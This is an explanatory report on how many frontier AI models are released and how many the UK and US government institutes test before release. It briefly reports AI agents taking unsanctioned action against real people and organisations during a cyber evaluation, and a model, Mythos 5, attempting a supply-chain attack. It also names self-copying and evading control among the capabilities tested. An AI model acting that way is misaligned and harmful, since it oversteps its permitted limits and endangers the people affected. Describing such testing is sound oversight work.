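# Frontier AI releases and government pre-release testing: how many models ship, how many are tested, and why the numbers differ

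## What government pre-release testing is and who does it

In pre-release testing, an outside body examines an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. Official documents mostly call this pre-deployment testing. Developers also test their own models, but Rishi Sunak, who founded the UK's testing institute as prime minister, argued that governments should check them too because "companies can't be left to mark their own homework" (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

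Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available when they come out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a clear example. Less clear cases are common because there is no agreed threshold for "near", so the number of frontier models depends on the cut-off used.

The government bodies that do this work have various names, but this report calls them all "institutes". The two most relevant here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have set up similar bodies, including France and Japan.

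### What happens in a test

A developer gives the institute access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during or after training, and the institute's staff evaluate it. Each evaluation is one testing exercise on one version, so a single model can account for several evaluations. The version the developer releases to the public may differ from the one the staff tested.

The AI Security Institute evaluates models for cyber, chemical and biological misuse, for autonomous capabilities, and for the effectiveness of safeguards. In cyber, testers check whether a model can find weaknesses in software, write code that exploits them, and chain the steps of an attack together. In chemistry and biology, CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), looks at computational skills such as predicting and designing biological molecules, according to NIST's *Express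 Interest in Working With CAISI* (December 2025). Autonomous capabilities include a model's ability to do AI research without human help, copy itself and evade attempts to control it. Safeguards are the refusals and filters meant to stop users from getting dangerous help, and staff test them by trying to get around them.

Testing a model's capabilities calls for a different version of the model than testing its safeguards. If a model refuses to write an attack, testers can't tell whether it could have written one. So developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026). Specialists from other parts of government may take part, and some of the work can take place in classified settings.

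In a recent example, UK AISI tested models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest cyber test so far, which had strong security controls and no planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had planned to use the test for months.

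The Prime Minister saw the findings before the institute published them on 1 December 2026. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, then used them to press organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet and to fix vulnerabilities within hours. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against reading too much into the result, because the models ran with their cyber safeguards off and the test gave no evidence that they could evade a capable security team.

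OpenAI responded that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version had tighter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The findings appeared about two weeks after the model's release, but it still counts as tested before release because the classification depends on when the testing took place, not when the findings were published.

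The institutes do not publish most of their findings in full. According to techUK (2024), UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game them, and it publishes selected results, leaving out proprietary and security-sensitive material. The rest goes to officials and to the developer, who may choose whether to fix the problems found. NIST calls such fixes "voluntary product improvements".

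### Advice without a veto

Neither institute can block a release. UK AISI is not a regulator. As techUK summarised its approach, an evaluation gives early warning of potential harm but does not certify a model as "safe" or "unsafe", and the developer decides whether to release it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to compel companies to share anything, including their models, and that changing this would take legislation. When the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for tougher international rules on AI at the end of November 2026, he still offered companies UK AISI's help with evaluation rather than requiring them to accept it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

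The American position is much the same. In May 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department includes NIST, said of AI models that "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). CAISI has a part in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment, but its remit, as of late November 2026, still refers to voluntary agreements with developers.

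The institutes therefore have the influence of a well-informed adviser. That influence can be considerable, since a company that ignores a government's warning and then has an accident will have to explain its decision. But the developer decides whether to give an institute access to a model and whether to delay a release after a bad result.

### Where the two institutes came from

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government began to assemble in the summer of 2023. On 2 November 2023, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, ministers made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. Its mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity", according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the then technology secretary to the chair of a House of Lords committee. The institute had begun pre-deployment testing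 by February 2024.

In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, the official reason was to focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Critics saw a retreat from safety more broadly. The institute continued to test unreleased models. In July 2026 the government broke up the institute's parent department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, as set out in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

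The American body also dates from November 2023, when the Biden administration created it inside NIST as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set out a framework for giving the institute access to major new models. The British and American institutes had already agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly. The AI Security Institute's list of posts has two joint pre-deployment evaluations from later that year, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. Both institutes can fairly count each of these models, so adding their totals together would count the models twice.

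On 3 June 2025 Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* described a sharp change of mission, towards American competitiveness and threats from foreign models. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* said that the core function, evaluating frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, had stayed largely the same. This seems right about the testing, though the centre also took on a larger role in assessing foreign systems, particularly Chinese ones.

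A second round of agreements prompted that judgement. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to evaluations before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to match the new administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part. That is true only if Meta is not a major frontier developer, but a British parliamentarian who asked ministers in January 2026 about access to "the most recent frontier AI models" named Meta along with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

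The centre has since changed its name again. In late September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and by 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* called CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The agreements and evaluations relevant to the count use the older name, which is also easier to distinguish from that of its British counterpart.

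### Tests before release, tests after it, and research

An agreement between an institute and a developer usually covers several kinds of work, and pre-release testing is only one of them. The 2024 evaluation of o1 was pre-release testing in the plain sense, because the institutes had the model before the public did and OpenAI could still have changed it.

CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 after the model's release, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that it published the trained parameters, so anyone can run the model and nobody can recall it. Governments and users can still learn about such a model from a later assessment, but the assessment cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded. A late test is more useful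 for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can still tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model.

Joint research doesn't have to involve a particular release. UK AISI signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. Such research can lead to better tests and safeguards later, but it doesn't add to the number of models tested.

The US and UK headline totals combine pre-release testing with other work, so neither can be used as a count of frontier models tested before release. In May 2026, NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, directly after a sentence about testing before release, assessment after release and other research. When a minister gave the UK figure of over 30 models in October 2025, he explained that the institute tests both before and after deployment (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

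### How to describe the gap

To introduce the remaining terms, suppose developers release ten frontier models between January and June. An institute tests six of them before release and a seventh a week after its release.

The *coverage rate* is the share of releases in a period that the institute tested before release, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. The seventh test may be useful, but it does not count toward the rate. The rate also depends on which releases are counted. Developers often issue major updates, which are new versions that keep an existing name or number but differ enough in capabilities or safeguards that old test results may no longer hold. If developers also issued five major updates in the half-year and the institute tested none of them, counting them would lower the coverage rate to 6 out of 15, or 40%, even though the institute had done the same testing.

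*Release cadence* is how many frontier models and major updates come out in a period and how closely together. It can be compared with the institute's *testing throughput*, which is how many models it can test to a stated depth in the same period. If throughput is eight models per half-year, again leaving updates aside, the institute tested one fewer than it could have, and only six of the seven in time. A lack of capacity over the half-year can therefore explain at most two of the four misses, so each miss has to be examined separately.

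Two models arrived in the same week, both two weeks from launch, and the staff had time to test only one before then. They tested the other after its launch. This is a *resource limit*, which more money, staff or computing power would remove; in this case, a second team would have allowed them to test both models before launch.

Two more came from a company that has no agreement with the institute and never offered them for testing. This is an *access limit*, meaning that the institute does not receive the model or receives it too late, and a larger budget or more staff would not help. A real case occurred in the autumn of 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access resumed after 17 days.

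The last of the four models did reach the institute, but only two days before launch. The time between an institute receiving a model and the model's release is the *access window*, and the test needed one of ten days. This is also an access limit, though a less clear-cut one. If extra staff working in parallel could finish the test in two days, the limit would be one of resources instead. But some work can't be divided that way, however many people the institute hires.

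So the institute missed 40% of releases. More money would have let it test another 10% of releases. The remaining 30% make up the *structural gap*, the share that would go untested under present law and release practice however well governments funded the institutes. A law requiring developers to hand over every model a month before release could close most of this gap without adding testers, though the institute might then run into its resource limit much sooner.

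Real models are harder to sort, partly because governments do not publish a list of the models they test. When asked in January 2026 which developers had given UK AISI early access to their latest models, the minister declined to give a running commentary (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Outsiders have to piece the record together from separate announcements before they can start to work out whether the institutes test too few models because they lack means, because they lack access, or because models arrive too fast and too close together for any institute to keep up.

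## Counting the releases

The coverage rate is the share of releases that were tested, so it depends on what counts as a release. The total for 2025 could be 3 if only the very largest training runs count, or about 88 if every notable model does. The table below counts releases in four ways, some with more than one version. Most of the figures are tallies from lists that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, publishes for other purposes. Epoch did not produce the yearly totals itself.

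| Unit | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Limits of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP | at least 10 | at least 12 | unknown | Developers rarely disclose compute |
| Training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP | 0 | 3 | unknown | Two of the three are speculative |
| Models that set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 6 | 7 | 4 | To 13 August 2026 |
| The same, plus other models that beat the old record that day | 7 | 9 | 6 | To 13 August 2026 |
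| Named releases by developers that had a CAISI agreement at the time | 6 | 24 | 24 | To 13 August 2026; scored models only |
| Named releases by the five developers that have one now | 30 | 41 | 29 | To 13 August 2026; scored models only |
| All releases scored on the index | 62 | 60 | 58 | To 13 August 2026; includes very small models |
| All notable base models | about 79 | 88 | about 99 | Trend line for full years, not a count |

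### Training runs above a compute threshold

A FLOP, or floating point operation, is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The number of these steps used to train a model is a rough guide to how capable it will be. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten trillion trillion steps, as a threshold for models that may pose "systemic risks". Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that many.

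The main advantage of this unit is that an institute could book staff months ahead, because a developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts. Nobody can know that early whether a model will set a record. A developer also can't change the count by renaming a model.

Outsiders seldom know how much compute was used to train a model. In mid-2025 Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but couldn't rule out. The list doesn't give release dates, but Epoch's capability data does for 20 of the 33: one came out in 2023, ten in 2024 and nine in the first half of 2025. Epoch has since published estimates above the threshold for three more models from 2025: GPT-5, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and xAI's Grok 4. That makes at least 12 for the year. Three of these also pass 10²⁶ FLOP: Grok 3, Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude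 Opus 4.

Epoch labels only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. It inferred many of the others from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute. Its range for Claude Opus 4 is 5×10²⁵ to 2×10²⁶, so the model may fall below the higher threshold.

Few 2026 releases can be counted, because Epoch has no compute estimate for most closed models. It estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model released in April 2026, was trained with 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. The model scores about as well as GPT-5, but an institute that chose models by the threshold alone would not test it.

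### When two variants count as one model

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts training runs rather than product names, so all the variants that developers post-train from one base model count once. Developers first train a base model on a very large body of data. In post-training, they train it further to follow instructions, reason at length or refuse certain requests. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, count as a single model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3.

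This rule works for forecasting how much computing power the industry will use, because the expensive training run happened once and the variants are numerous and hard to track. But a tester who follows it could miss important models, since Epoch concedes that some variants could be significant in their own right. R1 came out 25 days after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher on Epoch's index, so a tester who assumed that V3's results also covered R1 would have badly underestimated it. By comparison, the industry took 15 months to gain 3.8 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

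Post-training can also change how readily a model refuses requests, so two variants with the same knowledge may differ in how easily a user can get at it. A tester therefore needs to count each new model or major update separately, even when it shares a base with another.

That still leaves out a lot of variants. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored a quarter of a point above the May version, and few people would call that a major update. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 4.3 points in October 2024 without changing its name, and the British and American institutes tested it again. The cut-off for a major update lies somewhere between those two gains, but the index isn't enough to place it, because a small change in a general score may hide a large change in a specific area such as cyber skills.

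Epoch's rule is also hard for outsiders to apply. Epoch lists GPT-4o and o1 as separate large training runs, although it thinks OpenAI probably built o1 on a model at least as good as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the two should be one entry, but only OpenAI knows whether it was.

### Models that set a record

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so it can still rank models that have reached the top score on individual benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to those two.

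Record-setters are the models most likely to do something dangerous that no earlier model could, so they would be a good choice for an institute that could test only a handful of models a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the leading model had changed 17 times since February 2024 and that a typical model kept the lead for about seven weeks, which suggests roughly how often an institute would have to be ready to test a new one.

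Epoch's table labels 23 models as state of the art on release. It divides them into two series, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for those that don't. Nine of the labeled models are from 2025, but two of those did not set an overall record. GPT-4.5, for example, was the best non-reasoning model when it came out in February 2025, but it scored five points below o1.

With a single running maximum, models set new records on six days in 2024, seven in 2025 and four in 2026 up to 13 August. On some of those days, a second model from the same company also beat the old record. For example, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini together in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro that December. Counting these companion models brings the 2025 total back to nine, though by a different method, and the 2026 total to six.

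The stricter count for 2026 has already risen to at least five. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026, above the August record of 162.5. The count may be higher, because Epoch's table ends before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Globaia also shows the record passing between companies 12 times since March 2023, but this is a different measure because it excludes cases where a company beat its own record.

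Some of these records are too narrow to mean much. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch also recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks. In the edition it used in early July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 beat the previous record and Claude Fable 5 did not. By September, Fable 5 beat the previous record and Opus 4.6 did not. A count of records should therefore come with the edition it is based on.

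A larger drawback is that a model can be dangerous without setting a record. Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026 and scored less than a point below the record, so it isn't counted, though a tester would be unlikely to have passed it without scrutiny.

### Releases by developers with agreements, and all releases

The institutes rely on voluntary access, so one fair count includes only models from companies that had agreed to give it. This is the best of the four units for judging how an institute performs under present arrangements, because it excludes models the institute had no prospect of seeing.

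The number of releases covered by agreements with CAISI depends on how the agreements' dates are treated. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since August 2024, and the other three developers only since May 2026. If a release counts only when an agreement was already in place, the totals for the three years are 6, 24 and 24. Applying today's list of five developers to all three years gives 30, 41 and 29. The first count is fairer to CAISI, while the second is better for spotting a trend. UK AISI has its own arrangements with developers, so its totals would differ.

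The last unit, all releases, includes the rest of the market, which neither version covers. It matters most to anyone worried about what the public can use. Epoch's scored list has 58 models for the first seven and a half months of 2026, compared with 60 for all of 2025. Most of the acceleration comes from outside the five developers. Other companies account for 29 of the 58, up from 19 in all of 2025, and 22 of those 29 are Chinese. An institute could test every model from its partners while the share of all releases it tests still falls.

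Part of the rise may reflect what Epoch chose to score. The 2024 total includes six sizes of one Alibaba coding model, the smallest of which would run on a phone. Epoch's separate collection of notable models has stricter criteria, such as heavy use, many citations or a state-of-the-art result. It held 70 base models for 2023, and Epoch extrapolated 88 for 2025 from growth of 12% a year. The same growth rate gives the table's figures for 2024 and 2026. These figures give a rough size for the field, but a coverage rate shouldn't be based on them.

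### What the 2025 forecasts predicted

Epoch was one of two groups that predicted in spring 2025 how many models would pass the compute thresholds. Its median projection was a cumulative total of 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Epoch first projected the size of the largest training run in each future year. It multiplied the money spent on chips by the performance each dollar buys and by the length of the run, and found that the largest run would grow 4.6 times a year. It then distributed the other models below that peak, following the pattern of 2010 to 2024 and adjusting for how many models would cluster near the top. Finally, it projected the number of notable models per year, drew that many from the distribution and counted how many passed the threshold.

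The scenarios differ in investment, the number of models per year and how many developers stay near the frontier. In the conservative scenario, the cost of the biggest computing cluster levels off at $30 billion, and three models a year come near the largest training run in size. In the aggressive one, the biggest cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030, and more than 50 models a year come close. Across the scenarios, the totals for the start of 2027 range from 10 to 80. The early totals depend heavily on how many models come near the largest run, and the historical trend for that number is weak.

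In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028 (90% confidence intervals). They expected the number of new models above these fixed thresholds to grow each year, but the number within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far to stay steady at 14 to 16 a year. Epoch's median forecast for a very similar quantity works out to about seven for 2026. The two forecasts were made a month apart and differ by a factor of two on the measure closest to an institute's yearly workload.

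Epoch's median forecast was ten models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2025, but public estimates put the number at three. Either the forecast was too high or developers did not disclose several such runs. If three is right, reaching 30 by January 2027 would take 27 new training runs of that size in one year. The five developers with agreements made 29 scored releases between January and mid-August, but these include small models and several that may share a base. Under Epoch's counting rule, 30 therefore looks too high, and the conservative figure of 10 looks more believable. This is a guess, because so much compute is undisclosed.

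GovAI's range for 10²⁵ is 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028. Reaching the low end from 33 in mid-2025 would take 20 new models a year, which looks well within reach because it is close to the pace of the first half of 2025. Reaching the high end would take 78 a year, about four times that pace.

### Where counts go wrong

Variants released on the same day inflate the count most. OpenAI and Anthropic have 24 entries for 2025 in Epoch's scored list, but only 16 launches if everything one company released on one day counts once. For 2026 up to August, the figures are 18 and 13. Such variants share a release date and version number, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna on 9 July 2026. But merging them isn't always right. GPT-5.6 Sol scores five points higher than Luna, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents that later pair as two models with different prices and purposes.

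Some trackers list the same model several times, once for each setting. The commercial tracker Artificial Analysis' page *GPT-6 Astra* lists that single release as five models, with labels such as Low and Max. Epoch's data have at least five rows for Claude Opus 4.6, one for each amount of reasoning it was allowed, all with the same index score. Trackers like these are useful for noticing that something has come out, but the developer's own announcement is the place to check whether it is a new model.

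A company may also sell one model with two levels of safeguards. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which is limited to organisations Anthropic has vetted. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), they run on the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. Fable blocks high-risk cyber and biology requests. The two releases therefore count as one model in a test of capabilities, which should be run on Mythos, but as two products in a test of safeguards.

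Confusing the two can also distort test scores. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an earlier Opus model answers instead. Fable 5 worked similarly, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that it fell back on Claude Opus 4.8 in roughly 8% of the tasks in one set of tests. The resulting score therefore partly reflected Opus 4.8's performance.

A model previewed before its release can be counted under more than one date. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so it can belong to either year. Grok 3 appeared in February 2025, but Epoch's index dates it to April. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners were already using Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before the model's public release. The effects were visible in June 2026, when 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities,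 more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Yet the preview has no entry in Epoch's scored list. The cleanest fix is to record both dates and use one of them for the whole count. For pre-release testing, that should be the date the public could first use the model.

Updates released under an old name can instead make the count too low. Google released versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, May and June 2025. Epoch counts these as three models, but a count by name would include only one. These updates are visible because the versions are dated. If a developer changes a model or its filters without changing the version label, the only clue may be that the same questions start to get different answers. No public list can capture every such change, so any count of updates is a minimum.

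Missing compute figures also lead to undercounting when people read a blank as "below the threshold". Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* explains that its online charts show only models for which it has an estimate, so counting the dots gives a lower total than the database. Releases can also be overcounted. Epoch's list of 33 included Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, a large training run that was still in progress at the time and had not produced a release.

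Release counts leave out models that developers use only inside the company. The public learns of these models mainly when somebody writes about them. According to Globaia, METR, an independent evaluator, studied the pace of research at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and used benchmark scores for unreleased models. Epoch's data also include a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, dated May 2026 and marked "Unreleased". Such models belong in a separate column, because a test can't be called pre-release if there is no release. If a developer does release one later, its staff may have been using it for months before any pre-release test.

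## Counting the tests the institutes report

Anyone can count releases from public lists, although the lists disagree. The only starting points for counting tests are two round numbers, more than 30 models for UK AISI and more than 40 evaluations for CAISI. These can't be used directly to calculate a coverage rate, but they give a rough idea of how much testing the institutes do.

### The totals as yearly rates

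On 22 December 2025, UK AISI director Adam Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's technical team "has now tested more than 30 of the world's most advanced models". The starting date for this count comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the same month, which covers evaluations since November 2023.

The American figure comes from NIST, which announced on 5 May 2026 that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations". NIST didn't say when the count began. August 2024, when the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, is a reasonable starting point, though the institute was nine months old by then and may already have completed some evaluations.

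| Total | Period | Months | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, more than 30 models | November 2023 to December 2025 | 25 | 30 ÷ 25 × 12 = 14.4, so at least 14 |
| CAISI, more than 40 evaluations | August 2024 to May 2026 | 20 | 40 ÷ 20 × 12 = 24 |
| CAISI, counted from its creation | November 2023 to May 2026 | 30 | 40 ÷ 30 × 12 = 16 |

The British rate is a minimum, and it can be raised slightly because a minister had already given the figure of over 30 models in October 2025. Thirty models in at most 24 months is at least 15 a year. The rate to December 2025 was probably no higher than about 19 a year, assuming the institute would have said "more than 40" once it passed 40.

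The American rate is less certain. If the centre finished none of its evaluations before August 2024 and the total was close to 40, the rate was about 24 a year. It would be lower if some evaluations were finished earlier, or almost 30 a year if none were and the total was nearer 50.

These averages cover periods when both institutes were young, so they may not reflect how many systems the institutes test now. Beaumont's heading for the British figure, "We tested more frontier AI systems than ever before", could mean that 2025 was the busiest year or only that the running total had grown. He gives no yearly breakdown.

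The British figure is also easy to mistake for one year's output, though it is a running total. Emran Mian, the top official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, repeated it in the annual report that DSIT (2026) published on 14 July 2026, seven months after Beaumont gave the same total. The report lists it among the achievements of the year to March 2026, and a reader who took it as that year's count would double the true rate.

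The total of 30 had almost certainly grown by the time Mian repeated it, because AISI's list of posts includes evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 published in the spring of 2026. If so, dividing 30 by the 32 months up to July 2026 understates the rate. It gives 11 a year, which looks like a slowdown.

The American total is also old, and AP's long account of the centre from November 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, gives no newer one. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 frontier models have been run on a new 600-question chemistry test. Scale AI developed the test in partnership with the centre but ran the models itself, so they don't belong in the government's total.

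### Why neither total counts models tested before release

The British institute must have run some of its tests after release, because it began evaluating in November 2023 and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on models released between 2022 and October 2025. The models from 2022, and most of those from 2023, were already public when the institute started. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) doesn't give the split between tests before and after release.

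According to the American announcement, the evaluations included some "on state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased". This covers only models that were still unreleased on 5 May 2026, so it does not separate all the pre-release tests from the rest. If CAISI tested a model in January and the developer launched it in March, the test was a pre-release test, but the model was no longer unreleased in May. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* shortened the wording to "some on unreleased models", which a reader could easily take to mean the pre-release tests.

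Both institutes also test open-weight models that are already public, but these tests do not count toward the number of models tested before release. CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months. The gap suggests how long a developer's safeguards can limit access to a dangerous capability before it appears in an open model.

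NIST also has not explained what it counts as one evaluation, and different definitions would give very different totals. In November 2025, for example, UK AISI published a single study of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) that covered Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. That could count as one evaluation or three, and if the institute also tested each model's cyber skills, the total could be six.

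So CAISI's rate of 24 evaluations a year doesn't show that it tests more models than UK AISI. If CAISI ran an average of two evaluations per model, its 40 evaluations covered about 20 models, or 12 a year, fewer than UK AISI's 15. The true average could be higher or lower.

The two totals also overlap. The institutes ran two joint tests in 2024, and the overlap is probably larger than that because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all have arrangements with both institutes. In July 2026 the institutes published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which could add one to each institute's next total.

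Dividing the British total of 30 models by the number of models released in 2024 and 2025 doesn't give the share tested before release, because the total includes some models from before 2024 and some that the institute tested only after release. Thirteen models set a new overall record on Epoch's index in those two years, and dividing 30 by 13 gives an impossible coverage rate of about 230%. Dividing 30 by all 122 releases that Epoch scored in the same period gives 25%, which looks plausible but is wrong for the same reasons.

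### What the British institute publishes

UK AISI publishes mostly aggregate information about the 30 models it has tested. The charts in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* track the best result so far in each area, and the institute says it doesn't aim to compare particular models or developers.

The aggregate results still give a fair idea of how fast the frontier is moving, even though most of the models behind them aren't named. By late 2025, models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Safeguards had also improved. Of two models released six months apart, the later one took experts 40 times as much effort to break for some kinds of malicious request. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

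The titles and summaries in AISI's list of posts, which runs to 26 October 2026, identify three models as tested before release: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The actual number may be higher, because many summaries don't say when the test took place.

System cards are a second source of information about government tests. Developers usually release one with a new model to describe its capabilities, risks and tests. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, recent cards cite findings from UK AISI and none from CAISI. Outsiders can therefore sometimes use a system card to confirm a UK AISI test, which is much harder to do for a CAISI test.

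The British institute has also published some of its own failures. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. In October it published an analysis of why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (compromising software that other people rely on). These disclosures are some reason to trust the institute's other reports, but it still hasn't published a list of the models it has tested, so outsiders can't check its total.

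### The June 2026 restrictions on CAISI

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI and security on 2 June 2026. A week later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings for the time being (Amrith Ramkumar, "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow", 9 June, as identified in Budd (2026), *CAISI Letter*).

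Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the article. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, gave the instruction to pause public reports on model reviews while the government put the order into effect. The *Journal* linked the pause to growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Officials expected CAISI to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

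The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, and in the statement Gizmodo quotes, the White House neither confirms nor denies the instruction. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and another senior official on 30 June to ask that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible". His letter, reproduced in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to "reports" of the instruction, so it isn't independent confirmation. The halt in publishing is better established than the instruction. By 8 November, AP was reporting as fact that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

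The stop does not seem to have been complete, at least at first. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July on the British institute's website, and NIST's site lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released a week after the *Journal*'s story. In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked the commerce secretary why CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna 2026), which suggests that it was still publishing other information about them. Probably some work on Chinese models continued to appear for a while and reports on unreleased American models did not. This is an inference from a few documents, and reading the instruction itself could settle the question.

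Outsiders could never check most of the 40 evaluations, so the pause removed less information than the headlines implied. But outsiders have lost the main way to see which models CAISI has tested since June, what it found and whether its output has risen or fallen. The public record of its agreements has also shrunk. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed the section of its website on the deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May without explanation, although the text of the announcement is still available on a press-release service.

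The June order also moves some testing to agencies that publish less. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Those agencies also set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that all federal testing under the order comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements.

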